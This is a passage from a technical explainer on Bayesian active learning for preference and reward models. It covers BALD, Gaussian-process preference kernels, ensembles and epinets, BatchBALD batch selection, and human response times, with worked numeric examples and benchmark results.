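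The approximation also connects BALD to Fisher information. Suppose the posterior for a utility difference is narrow, with variance σ². Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small change in the utility difference changes the choice probability by m(1 − m) times as much, so V is about m²(1 − m)²σ² and

BALD ≈ m(1 − m)σ² / (2 ln 2)

The factor m(1 − m) makes near-ties informative, and BALD multiplies it by the learner's remaining uncertainty about the utility difference. In *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) use related approximations to show that several methods with different motivations estimate BALD or a closely related quantity.

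BALD therefore gives different scores to the two $32 questions that uncertainty sampling scored equally. The question about saving an hour, whose value the learner already knows to within $1, scores 0.0006 bits, and the question about avoiding a change of trains scores 0.35 bits.

### A distribution over utility functions

So far each model has been a short list of numbers. Houlsby and colleagues wanted to score comparisons without assuming that utility is a weighted sum of features, so they used a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The utilities of any finite set of options follow a joint bell curve, with a mean for each option and a covariance for each pair. A function called the kernel, k(a, b), sets the covariances before any answers arrive. It is usually high for similar options, so learning that someone likes one seaside hotel raises the estimated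 utilities of similar ones.

If people reported utilities as numbers with bell-curve noise, the posterior would be another Gaussian process, and simple formulas would give its mean and covariance. A comparison reveals only which utility seemed higher, which gives the posterior a more complicated shape, so learners approximate it with a bell curve. Laplace's method centres the curve on the posterior's peak and matches the curvature there. Expectation propagation takes the answers one at a time, matches the mean and variance that each implies, and repeats this until the results stop changing. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) shows that changing the answer model lets the same framework represent people who can't tell very similar options apart, or who have several conflicting utilities.

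BALD needs the uncertainty about a utility difference, not about each utility separately. If utility u is a Gaussian process, so is the difference g(a, b) = u(a) − u(b). Expanding the covariance of two differences gives what Houlsby and colleagues call the preference kernel:

k_pref((a, b), (c, d)) = k(a, c) + k(b, d) − k(a, d) − k(b, c)

With this kernel, any Gaussian process method for yes-or-no classification can learn from comparisons. Swapping the two options reverses the sign of g, so the probabilities of "A over B" and "B over A" always add up to one.

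The kernel also keeps BALD from favoring comparisons between near-identical options, which are always near-ties but provide almost no information. The variance of g(a, b) is k(a, a) + k(b, b) − 2k(a, b). Suppose each hotel's utility has a variance of 2. If two hotels are unrelated, their covariance is zero and the difference in their utilities has a variance of 4. If they are very similar, with a covariance of 1.95, the variance is only 0.1. Each similar hotel's utility is still uncertain, but the difference is almost certainly close to zero, so BALD gives the comparison a low score.

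### The closed-form score

Let g be the utility difference between a pair's two options, scaled so that the person chooses option A with probability Φ(g), and let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of g under the approximate posterior. The probability of choosing A, averaged over that posterior, is exactly Φ(μ/√(σ² + 1)), so a larger σ² pulls the prediction towards 50%.

The models' average entropy has no exact formula, since it requires averaging h(Φ(g)) over a bell curve. Houlsby and colleagues noticed that h(Φ(g)) itself looks very much like a bell curve, exp(−g²/(π ln 2)). At g = 1, for instance, the entropy is 0.631 bits and the bell curve gives 0.632, and the two never differ by more than 0.003. The average of one bell curve over another does have an exact formula, so the score becomes

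BALD ≈ h(Φ(μ/√(σ² + 1))) − C/√(σ² + C²) × exp(−μ²/(2(σ² + C²)))

where C = √(π ln 2 / 2), or about 1.04.

The pair of similar hotels has a mean difference of 0 and a variance of 0.1, so it lies exactly on the estimated decision boundary. The forecast for this pair has 1 bit of entropy and the models' average entropy is 0.957 bits, so the score is about 0.04 bits. The pair of unrelated hotels has a mean difference of 1 and a variance of 4. The forecast is 67% for hotel A, which has an entropy of 0.912 bits, and the models' average entropy is 0.419 bits. The score is about 0.49 bits, more than ten times as high, although this pair is further from the boundary.

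The difference comes from how far each answer moves the learner's estimate. *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (Ryzhov, 2026) gives formulas for the mean and variance after a single comparison. For the similar hotels, an answer moves the estimated difference from 0 to 0.08 or −0.08. For the unrelated hotels, it moves the estimate from 1 to 1.96 if the person picks A and to −0.97 if they pick B, so an unexpected answer reverses the learner's view of which hotel is better.

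The closed form works only if h uses base-2 logarithms, as *Active Learning with Weak Supervision for Gaussian Processes* (2022) specifies. With natural logarithms, the similar hotels would score 0.693 − 0.957 = −0.26, which is impossible because an expected information gain can't be negative.

Either part of the formula can be estimated by random sampling. BoTorch, a software library from Meta, computes the averaged prediction exactly but by default estimates the models' average entropy from 1,024 random draws of the utility difference. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2023) estimates both parts from samples. In its problem, a decision maker weighs several goals, such as a drug's efficacy against its side effects, and utility depends on whichever goal is doing worst relative to its weight. The learner draws possible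 weights from the posterior, computes the choice probability under each, and compares the entropy of the averaged probability with the average entropy across the draws. This method works for any answer model that gives probabilities.

Under Bradley–Terry, even the averaged prediction needs an approximation. *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample* (2024) divides the mean utility difference by √(1 + πσ²/8), where σ² is the variance of that difference, before applying the logistic curve. A mean difference of 1 gives a forecast of 73% if the variance is 0 and 65% if it is 4.

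### When BALD also picks the nearest tie

BALD and uncertainty sampling choose the same question if every candidate question has the same response noise, because the models' average entropy is then a constant and can't affect the ranking. For example, suppose the traveller errs one time in ten at every price. After they take the fast train at $32, the forecast is 50-50 at about $46, so both rules choose that price next. If the traveller never errs, the constant is zero and both rules still choose the same question.

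They can also agree when noise is greatest near the boundary, provided the learner can move a question onto the boundary without changing σ². Cox and de Vries (2015), in *A Bayesian binary classification approach to pure tone audiometry*, studied such a case in hearing tests. The patient says whether a tone was audible, and the learner estimates the threshold, the quietest audible level, as a smooth function of frequency. Cox and de Vries used bell-curve approximations to both entropies to prove that, at any given frequency, BALD is highest when the loudness equals the estimated threshold. BALD therefore always picks a near-tie, at the frequency whose threshold has the largest variance.

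The traveller's questions have the same structure. The learner can set the price of each benefit to its current best estimate, $32 for the hour and $32 for avoiding a change, and then ask about whichever value is more uncertain. A fixed collection of pairs does not allow this, because the learner cannot adjust a pair's μ or σ², and the pair nearest the boundary may already have a small σ².

In Cox and de Vries's simulations, BALD often chose tones at the edges of the frequency range, where thresholds were uncertain but mattered less to audiologists. BALD gives equal weight to all information about the model, whether or not it is useful, so Cox and de Vries suggested weighting the score by frequency.

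Houlsby and colleagues offer a partial remedy when some parameters are of no interest in themselves. They average the predictions over those parameters before computing the models' entropies, so that only differences due to the parameters of interest count as disagreement. Suppose the learner knows w but not how careful the traveller is. At a price well below w, a careful traveller takes the fast train 99% of the time and a careless one 80% of the time. If the two types are equally likely, the question scores 0.083 bits, all of it for information about carefulness. Averaging over carefulness first reduces the score to zero. Other acquisition functions go further and score a question by how much it would improve decisions.

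### Maximum-entropy sampling and query by committee

Maximum-entropy sampling, which Sebastiani and Wynn described in 2000, chooses the question with the most uncertain answer. For yes-or-no questions, this is uncertainty sampling applied to the averaged prediction. Sebastiani and Wynn designed it for numerical answers with the same noise everywhere, where ignoring the noise doesn't change which question is chosen. *Bayesian Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Gaussian Processes* (2022) shows that BALD also chooses the input with the largest predictive variance in that setting.

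Maximum-entropy sampling does not separate response noise from epistemic uncertainty, which matters when learning from choices. Houlsby and colleagues mention demonstrations in which "information-based" active learning performed badly because it kept asking about points near the boundary or in noisy regions. They argue that this flaw in maximum-entropy sampling was the cause, and that BALD does not share it.

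Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced in 1992, uses disagreement to choose questions. The learner draws several models at random from those that fit the data, each model votes for the answer it gives the higher probability, and the learner asks the question with the most even vote. The votes don't reflect how confident each model is. If two models give probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 to an answer, the vote splits as evenly as for 0.9 and 0.1, but the BALD score is only 0.0003 bits instead of 0.531. The rule can also miss disagreement. Models with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.6 vote the same way, although the question scores 0.21 bits. Computing BALD from a sample of models amounts to query by committee with probabilities in place of votes.

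### The 2011 and 2012 experiments

Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with random selection, maximum-entropy sampling and query by committee with 2 or 100 members. They also compared it with Tong and Koller's support vector machine method and the informative vector machine, which estimates the fall in posterior entropy directly. The remaining methods selected questions by their expected effect on prediction errors.

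They built three artificial datasets to expose particular weaknesses. The first had a block of noisy points on the decision boundary. Maximum-entropy sampling and query by committee did poorly there, as expected, because the forecasts in the block stay near even no matter how many labels are collected. The informative vector machine also failed. It was designed to thin out data that already have labels, so it uses those labels to choose points. It picked noisy points mostly from one class, which made the posterior shrink quickly but artificially. The second dataset had a block of uninformative points far from the boundary, and the third was a noise-free checkerboard, on which maximum-entropy sampling matched BALD.

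The real data came from eight classification datasets in the UCI repository, a public collection of test datasets. One task was to tell apart similar letters, such as E and F. Houlsby and colleagues counted how many more labels each other method needed than BALD to reach 97.5% of the performance achieved with the whole data pool. On average, every other method needed more. The closest, a method by Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, needed a median of 1.4 more labels, but it took far more computation and used the test inputs, which BALD did not use. Maximum-entropy sampling and query by committee were also close.

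On several of these datasets, maximum-entropy sampling did as well as BALD, which Houlsby and colleagues take as a sign that the data contain little noise. The benchmarks show that choosing questions deliberately beats choosing them at random, but they are therefore a weak test of whether subtracting response noise helps. BALD also beat random selection on three preference datasets, but the researchers had made these by turning numerical data into comparisons, not by asking people for their preferences.

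Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2012) reported a better test in *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*. They used existing data on people's preferences among films and types of sushi, along with British election results, soil measurements and synthetic data. They ran three models on each of the five datasets, with up to 1,000 users. For sushi and films, each user started with five known comparisons, and the learner then chose ten more from a pool of 35.

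BALD had lower error than random selection in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. It was significantly better than maximum-entropy sampling in nine and significantly worse in two. With a model that shares information between users, the error on sushi after ten questions was 17.6% for random selection, 15.1% for maximum-entropy sampling and 14.4% for BALD. For films, the figures were 19.5%, 17.0% and 16.3%. In both cases, almost four-fifths of BALD's improvement over random selection came from avoiding predictable questions, which maximum-entropy sampling also does.

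### Errors in the posterior

Every BALD score depends on the posterior used to compute it. Houlsby and colleagues tested their approximations on a cancer dataset by measuring how much less information the chosen question carried than the best one available. They used a very large number of random samples as the reference. Replacing the entropy curve with a bell curve lost only 0.16% of the information. Approximating the posterior with expectation propagation lost about 7%, and Laplace's method lost about 40%. These figures come from a single dataset, but they suggest that a learner gains more from a better posterior than from a more exact scoring formula.

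The posterior is least reliable at the start, which may explain BALD's poor first picks. Houlsby and colleagues fixed the kernel's settings in advance so that every method would face the same conditions. Those settings determine, for example, how quickly utility can change from one option to the next. With only a few answers, a model with unsuitable settings can overfit, and the places where its predictions conflict may then provide little information about the person. Keeping a distribution over the settings would help but takes much more computation, so they recommend tuning the settings after the random opening questions instead.

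Errors can also build up over a long series of questions. The fastest methods update an approximate posterior after each answer and treat the result as exact when the next answer arrives. Ryzhov found that comparing distant options reduces uncertainty more, while comparing close ones limits the build-up of errors. His method picks an informative pair, then chooses at random between that pair and other pairs on the line between its two options. He proved that the resulting estimates converge to the true utility differences, even though every update is approximate.

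## Estimating disagreement in practice and choosing a batch

Except in small problems, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Learners instead draw a sample of models that fit the earlier answers and measure how much those models disagree about each candidate question. The sample has to include models that differ on questions the earlier answers don't settle, because BALD can't detect disagreement that is missing from the sample.

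### Scoring with a sample of models

Suppose the learner can draw K models from its approximate posterior. It then computes each BALD score, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the models' average entropy, like this:

```
draw models θ[1], ..., θ[K] from the posterior
for each candidate query x:
    for k = 1 to K:
        q[k] = probability of answer "A" to x under θ[k]
    m = average of q[1], ..., q[K]
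    score[x] = h(m) - average of h(q[1]), ..., h(q[K])
ask the query with the highest score
```

The function h is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. The learner should use the same K models for every candidate question. Otherwise one question may score higher than another only because the models drawn for it happened to be more varied.

Scores estimated from a few models are rough. Under the variance approximation to BALD, the score from K models averages (K − 1)/K of the true score, so scores from five models are a fifth too low on average. This bias hardly changes the ranking of questions because it lowers all scores by about the same proportion, but random error can change the ranking a lot. If the models' predictions roughly follow a bell curve, the typical error in their estimated variance is about 70% of the true value with five models and 14% with 100.

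### Linear models and Gaussian processes

Sampling is easiest when utility is a weighted sum of a few features. The learner could draw 10,000 sets of weights at random and discard those that contradict the answers, but if each answer halves the possibilities, only about ten sets remain after ten answers. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) wastes fewer draws. It makes small random changes to one set of weights and is more likely to keep a change that fits the answers better, so the sets it passes through eventually form a sample from the posterior. With a handful of weights, this is fast and close to exact. Linear models suit problems where somebody can list the features that matter, such as a train's price, speed and number of changes, because they can't represent a preference that depends on anything else.

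A Gaussian process does not assume a weighted sum, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of comparisons, so twice as many comparisons take eight times as long. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) used a Gaussian process to search for the best point of a standard test function using only comparisons. With two inputs, it processed an average of 850 comparisons in ten hours. With ten inputs, it ran out of memory after 650.

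A sparse approximation raises this limit by summarising the data with a small set of representative points. With 25 points and 1,000 comparisons, the main calculation shrinks from about 1,000³ operations to 25² × 1,000, which is 1,600 times fewer. Without the approximation, Gaussian processes are best suited to a few hundred comparisons between options with few features, when the shape of the utility function is unknown.

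### Sharing information between people

The models so far learn about each person from scratch. In 2012, Houlsby and colleagues proposed a Gaussian process model that shares information between people. It writes person u's utility difference as a weighted sum of D functions that everyone has in common:

g_u(A, B) = w_u1 × h_1(A, B) + … + w_uD × h_D(A, B)

For films, one function might give comedies higher values than dramas, and another might give recent films higher values than old ones. The model estimates the functions from everyone's answers, so it needs a new person's answers mainly to estimate that person's weights. Houlsby and colleagues used 20 functions. The model also predicted well on synthetic data generated from only five, so the extra functions did little to worsen its predictions.

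With 100 users and 20 comparisons from each, sharing reduced the error rate from 21.7% with separate models to 16.6% for films, and from 18.7% to 16.3% for sushi. An older multi-user method was about as accurate on these two datasets but took almost five times as long to train. Adding information about the users made predictions worse on all four real datasets, apparently because users with similar characteristics did not have similar preferences.

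Sharing a model across users reduced error more than choosing questions with BALD. After ten further questions per user, the shared model with random questions had a lower error rate than separate models with BALD on all five datasets. For films, the error rates were 19.5% and 22.5%, respectively. Researchers with many respondents should therefore consider pooling their answers before refining the acquisition function, unless they expect new respondents to have tastes unlike any already in the data.

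### Neural networks

Reward models for text, images or robot movements are usually neural networks with thousands to billions of parameters. MCMC over so many parameters is rarely practical, so researchers use rougher approximations.

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting values, sometimes with a different random part of the data for each. Each network counts as one sampled model. Ensembles need no special software, but training time and memory grow with the number of networks, so many ensembles have only five. They are a reasonable choice when the networks are small and start from scratch. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) compared ensembles with dropout on simulated control tasks and got the best results by asking questions on which an ensemble's members disagreed. Different random starting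 values alone gave the members enough variety.

A version for text that needs less computation keeps one language model fixed and trains several small networks, called heads, on the features it computes. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, recommends two penalties during training. One keeps each head near its random starting values, so that the heads stay different from one another. The other keeps the predicted utilities near zero. Without the second penalty, two heads could predict identical choices while one rated every reply 10 points higher, and the spread between their utilities would not reflect disagreement about which reply is better. BALD avoids this problem if the learner computes it from choice probabilities, because the extra 10 points cancel out.

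Dropout gets many models from one network. It switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step and again whenever the network makes a prediction. Each pattern of switched-off units counts as one sampled model. This takes little more computation than training a single network. But the share of units switched off is a fixed setting, so the disagreement among the sampled models need not shrink as answers accumulate. Dropout makes sense mainly as a first attempt with a network that already uses it.

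An epistemic neural network takes an extra random input, called an index, and each value gives a different sampled model. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, do this with an epinet, a small add-on that takes the index and the main network's features and outputs a correction to the prediction. This works much like having many small heads on one shared network. Part of the epinet keeps its random initial weights, which makes the corrections vary with the index. The trained part learns to cancel this variation where there are data, so it remains where there are none. *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* (2021) points out that an ensemble of M networks can provide only M samples. The learner can draw any number of samples from an epinet.

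Osband and colleagues judge such methods by their joint predictions, which give a probability to each combination of answers to several questions. Joint predictions can differ even when the predictions for each single question are the same. Suppose one person is indifferent between tea and coffee, and another has a firm preference that the learner doesn't know. The learner's forecast for one choice is 50/50 in both cases. Over two choices, the indifferent person has a 50% chance of picking the same drink twice, and the other person is certain to. On this kind of test, Osband and colleagues found that networks with an epinet outperformed ensembles of hundreds of networks, with far less computation. Epinets suit large pretrained networks for which a big ensemble would require too much computation, and Google DeepMind has used one to choose comparisons for language models.

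The Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the best-fitting parameters, needs only one trained network. It requires a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, which for 70 million parameters would mean almost 5 quadrillion entries. Most language-model versions therefore cover only the last layer and treat the rest of the network as known. With feature differences z between the two options in each comparison, the calculation is

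H = λI + sum over answers of q(1 − q) z zᵀ

variance of a utility difference = zᵀ H⁻¹ z

The sum is the Fisher information from the answers, and λI is the contribution of the prior. With a single weight and λ = 1, ten answers to tied comparisons with z = 1 raise H from 1 to 3.5, which reduces the variance from 1 to 0.29. *RewardUQ* leaves out the factor q(1 − q), as some earlier work does, because the learner would otherwise have to recompute the whole sum whenever the weights changed. With this shortcut, an answer that was almost certain in advance reduces the variance as much as an answer near a tie. Last-layer Laplace is the easiest method to add to a finished reward model, but it works well only if the features are good, because it does not account for uncertainty about them.

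*RewardUQ* compared last-layer Laplace, heads, a form of dropout, and an ensemble of adapters, which are small trainable additions to a language model's layers. Laplace came first in most settings but fell behind the heads on one of the three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the method. Laplace and the heads keep the language model fixed. They did much better when that model had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs, and worse than the other two methods when it had not. *RewardUQ* measured accuracy and whether the models were confident when they should have been, but did not test whether the uncertainty estimates led to better questions.

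### Updating without retraining

Most of these methods retrain on all earlier answers whenever a new one arrives. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoid this with Preference EKF. The name refers to the extended Kalman filter, which updates a bell-curve estimate one measurement at a time. The method works as follows:

1. Train the reward network briefly on eight comparisons and record how its parameters change.
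2. Find 200 directions that capture those changes, and describe each possible network by its position along them.
3. Start with a bell curve over these 200 coordinates.
4. After each answer, replace the Bradley–Terry curve with a straight line at the current estimate, and use the filter's formulas to update the mean and covariance.
5. Draw 100 positions from the bell curve, convert each into a full network, and compute BALD from their predictions.

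The covariance has 40,000 entries however large the network is. With a single parameter equal to the utility difference, the update is

gain = variance × slope / (slope² × variance + noise)

new mean = old mean + gain × (answer − predicted probability)

The slope of the Bradley–Terry curve is q(1 − q). Suppose the variance of the estimate is 1 and the noise setting is 0.07, the value that Zhou and Biyik use. An answer at a tie moves the mean by 0.94 and reduces the variance to 0.53. At a utility difference of 3, the expected answer moves the mean by only 0.03 and leaves the variance at 0.97. The method therefore learns most from near-ties, but it overstates how much it learns from them. Under Bradley–Terry, an answer at a tie has a variance of 0.25. With the noise set to 0.25, the answer would reduce the variance of the estimate only to 0.80.

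Zhou and Biyik tested five methods on 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots and mazes. Each method selected 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs of movement clips. A program answered the questions, and 5–15% of its answers were wrong. The scores below summarise how well each method predicted held-out answers over the whole series of questions, so improving early raises the score.

| Method | Gain from BALD over random questions | p-value of the gain | Preference EKF's lead, both using BALD |
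|---|---|---|---|
| Preference EKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | – |
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 |
| Laplace, whole network | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| MCMC, last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |

The ensemble gained most from choosing its questions, while Preference EKF's gain was small and not statistically significant. Judging from the figures, though, Preference EKF with random questions still appears to have been about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with BALD. As with the shared model for films and sushi, improving the model helped more than improving the questions. Preference EKF also took only 12 minutes, about a fifth of the ensemble's time, compared with almost 6 hours for Laplace and 13 hours for MCMC.

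On crowd-sourced human labels for the same kinds of task, all five methods predicted poorly, and none did better with questions chosen by BALD than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the labels mixed the preferences of different people, which a single bell curve can't represent.

Cercola and colleagues applied the last-layer Laplace approximation to language models. A small model with 70 million parameters generated several replies to each prompt. To choose two for comparison, the learner first drew one utility function from the posterior and took the reply with the highest utility. It then chose the second reply by combining two criteria, one favouring other strong replies and the other favouring the reply whose chance of winning varied most across the posterior. The baseline picked two replies at random.

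After 1,400 comparisons, the best mixture predicted 59.7% of held-out choices, against 56.1% for the baseline, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but from a single run. In that run, choosing rivals only for their strength worked best. Choosing them only by variance gave 58.7%, so much of the gain may have come from comparing good replies with each other rather than from seeking disagreement. Another reward model made the choices in place of human annotators. The posterior covered only about 512 parameters, although training changed about six million.

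### When the sampled models agree and are wrong

With any of these approximations, the sampled models can all make the same wrong prediction. BALD then skips the question that would reveal the error, as with the first-class tickets.

An early attempt to use ensembles of language models probably failed for this reason. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, started with almost 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their learner chose 4,096 of them, each time picking the one that looked most informative out of 16 drawn at random. The ensemble members had different random last layers and learned from different random halves of the data. Neither choosing the comparison on which the members' predictions varied most nor uncertainty sampling was significantly better than choosing at random.

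Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all began as copies of one pretrained language model. Fine-tuning works with few labels because the model stays close to what it learned in pretraining, but this also keeps the copies close to each other. If the pretrained features make long summaries look good, for example, every member may favour long summaries, however its last layer was initialised. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) also found that reward models built on the same pretraining data lack diversity.

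They checked this explanation with a test that other projects can copy:

1. Train a reward model on all the available labels and treat its predicted probabilities as the truth.
2. Generate artificial answers from those probabilities, and train the ensemble on a small part of them.
3. For each held-out comparison, measure how much the ensemble's members disagree and how far their averaged prediction is from the true probability.
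4. Compute the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the comparisons with the most disagreement also have the largest errors.

The correlation rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Real labels alone can't provide this test, because a surprising answer may be due to response noise. A calibration check would not have revealed the problem either, because the ensemble's averaged forecasts were well calibrated. For example, forecasts of about 80% were right about 80% of the time. Averaged forecasts can be well calibrated even if all the members are nearly identical.

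The result is now mainly of historical interest. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the only task was judging summaries, where random questions may be hard to beat. The test is still useful because a low correlation is a reason to change the posterior before trying another acquisition function. Gleave and Irving suggest building the ensemble from several separately pretrained models. Epinets and penalties that hold heads near their random initial weights keep some variety with less compute.

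### Why the best questions make a poor batch

A learner with a large network and many annotators can't retrain after every answer, so it has to choose a batch of questions, sometimes hundreds, before it sees any of the answers. Choosing the questions with the highest BALD scores often produces a batch of near-duplicates.

Suppose a traveller prefers either window or aisle seats, and either quiet or ordinary carriages, with all four combinations equally likely. The traveller's answers match their real preference 90% of the time for seats and 85% of the time for carriages. A question about the seat on the morning train and one about the seat on the evening train each score 0.531 bits, while a question about the carriage scores 0.390 bits. The two highest-scoring questions are therefore both about seats.

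Scored separately, the two seat questions add up to 1.062 bits, but the first answer already reveals most of what the second could. The traveller has a 41% chance of choosing the window twice, a 41% chance of choosing the aisle twice, and a 9% chance of each mixed pair. The entropy of this joint forecast is 1.680 bits. Response noise accounts for 0.938 bits, so the pair provides only 0.742 bits. One seat question and the carriage question together provide 0.921 bits, because neither answer helps predict the other.

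Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, score the batch as a whole in this way:

BatchBALD(x₁, …, x_b) = H[y₁, …, y_b | D] − sum over i of average over θ of H[y_i | x_i, θ]

The noise terms add because the model treats the answers as independent once θ is known. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) proves that adding the separate BALD scores overstates this joint score by exactly the information the answers share. The answers to the two seat questions share 0.320 bits.

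Trying every possible batch would take far too long, so BatchBALD builds one greedily. It starts with the highest-scoring question and repeatedly adds the one that raises the joint score most. Each question adds less to a larger batch than to a smaller one, so the greedy batch always has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible joint score.

Kirsch and colleagues tested BatchBALD on images of handwritten digits, choosing ten at a time. It needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 250 when they chose the images with the top BALD scores. When they put three slightly different copies of every image into the pool, choosing the top BALD scores did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD still did well. Preference data can also contain near-copies, such as several pairs of replies to one prompt that differ mainly in length.

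Computing the joint score takes longer as the batch grows, because ten comparisons have 1,024 possible combinations of answers and 50 have about 10¹⁵. Kirsch and colleagues therefore sample combinations at random for larger batches. The number of sampled models, K, also limits the batch size. The answers can at most identify which model is right, so the estimated joint score can't exceed log₂ K bits, which is 2.3 bits for five models and 6.6 for 100. If each question provides about half a bit, then with 100 models, questions beyond the first dozen or so appear to add almost nothing. With dropout, the learner must also use the same patterns of missing units for every question in the batch, or the calculation misses the overlap between questions.

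A simpler approximation subtracts only the overlap between each pair of questions. This avoids the long list of combinations but can subtract too much. For three copies of a noise-free question that scores 1 bit, it starts with a total of 3 bits and subtracts three pairwise overlaps of 1 bit each, which gives 0, although the true joint score is 1 bit. The full joint score is still used for smaller batches, for example in *ConBatch-BAL* (2025), which chooses batches under budget constraints.

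### Spreading a batch over different prompts

Batches for training language models are usually too large for BatchBALD. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, use a cheaper source of variety. Their method, BAL-PM, keeps a language model fixed, trains an ensemble of small heads on its features, and scores each comparison as

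score = BALD + β × entropy of the chosen prompts with this prompt added

The second term uses the distances between neighbouring prompts to estimate how widely the prompts are spread across the language model's features. A prompt far from those already chosen raises the entropy more than one close to them. The learner updates this term each time it adds a comparison to the batch, without a new label or retraining. The term also helps protect against false agreement, because the learner can choose an unfamiliar prompt even if all the heads agree about it.

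On two datasets of human choices between summaries, BAL-PM needed 33% and 68% fewer labels than random selection. The savings depend on whether distance in the features corresponds to a difference in what people care about. Two prompts can be far apart in topic while both comparisons test the same preference for short summaries, and the entropy term would count them as varied. The term is also computed only from prompts, so it can't distinguish between two pairs of summaries of the same post. A garbled prompt can be far from all the others without being worth an annotator's time. A very high weight β would make the learner select unusual prompts regardless of disagreement.

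### The first questions

At the start, the sampled models reflect little except the prior, so the prior's settings can determine which questions score highly. In a Gaussian process, the most important setting is often the kernel's length scale, the distance over which utilities remain similar. Suppose every utility has a prior variance of 1 and two hotels are a typical distance apart. With a common bell-shaped kernel and a length scale equal to that distance, the variance of their utility difference is 0.79. With a length scale ten times longer, the variance is 0.01, so the hotels' predicted utilities are nearly identical and BALD scores typical questions close to zero. With a length scale ten times shorter, the variance is almost 2 for nearly every pair, so BALD can't rank the questions, and an answer about one hotel reveals almost nothing about the rest.

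Houlsby and colleagues set the length scale to the median distance between options, which requires no answers. After the random opening questions, the learner can instead choose the value that makes the answers so far most probable.

In Preference EKF, the eight opening comparisons determine the 200 directions in which the network can later change. When Zhou and Biyik removed these comparisons and chose the directions at random, their method still did better than the other four. With only eight comparisons, the opening set mattered less than the filter's settings. If the prior is too wide and the noise setting too low, predictions improve for a few questions and then steadily worsen. The learner hardly improves at all if the prior is too narrow and the noise setting too high.

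Zhou and Biyik could try many settings because a program supplied the answers. A project limited to 60 human answers can't use them for such a search. It can take the settings from earlier respondents, or it can simulate people with plausible utilities and mistakes and check whether the learner recovers those utilities from 60 answers.

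## Asking questions that people can answer

Suppose a household robot has to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking the owner to compare a reach at 4.9 m/s with one at 5.1 m/s would halve the range, but only if the owner could tell the two apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show that a learner can rate a query as ideal even when nobody can answer it. The owner would have to guess, and the robot would treat the guess as evidence.

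### How people handle close calls

People take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them strongly enough. The evidence wavers for longer when the options are almost equal than when one is much better.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version of this model that gives the Bradley–Terry probabilities for the choice and also predicts how long it takes. If Δ is the utility difference and a tie takes one unit of time on average, then

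average decision time = tanh(Δ/2) / (Δ/2)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, levels off at 1 as Δ grows. The table combines this formula with the Fisher information from each choice. The last three columns are relative to a tie.

| Utility difference | Chance of choosing the better option | Decision time | Information | Information per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
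| 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

On these figures, slowness alone is a poor reason to avoid near ties. A choice at a difference of 3 takes 40% less time than a tie but provides 82% less information. Reading time strengthens the case for near ties, because people have to read both options even when the choice is easy.

The learner can also use response times as data. When someone picks the better option 95% of the time, another such choice reveals little about how strongly they prefer it, but a quick answer suggests a strong preference. Sawarni and colleagues' formula for the estimation error implies that recording response times more than triples the information at a difference of 3 and adds nothing at a tie, so easy questions lose much of their disadvantage. They tested the method on synthetic and semi-synthetic data. With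 real text, the learner would also have to separate deciding time from reading time.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots and can call a tie. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of chatbots, and 21.1% for pairs that were almost evenly matched. Even for those pairs, most votes picked a winner, because two chatbots can win equally often overall when one reply is clearly better in most comparisons.

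The tie rate also depends on the interface. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a user study of six ways to collect opinions. Participants expressed indifference significantly more often with one of the list-based interfaces than when comparing two options. People can also be inconsistent on questions that matter to them. For example, some change their answer when asked again which of two patients should receive a kidney.

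Near ties become a serious problem when people make more mistakes on them than the learner's answer model predicts. Research on robots shows how this can happen.

### Learning how a car should drive

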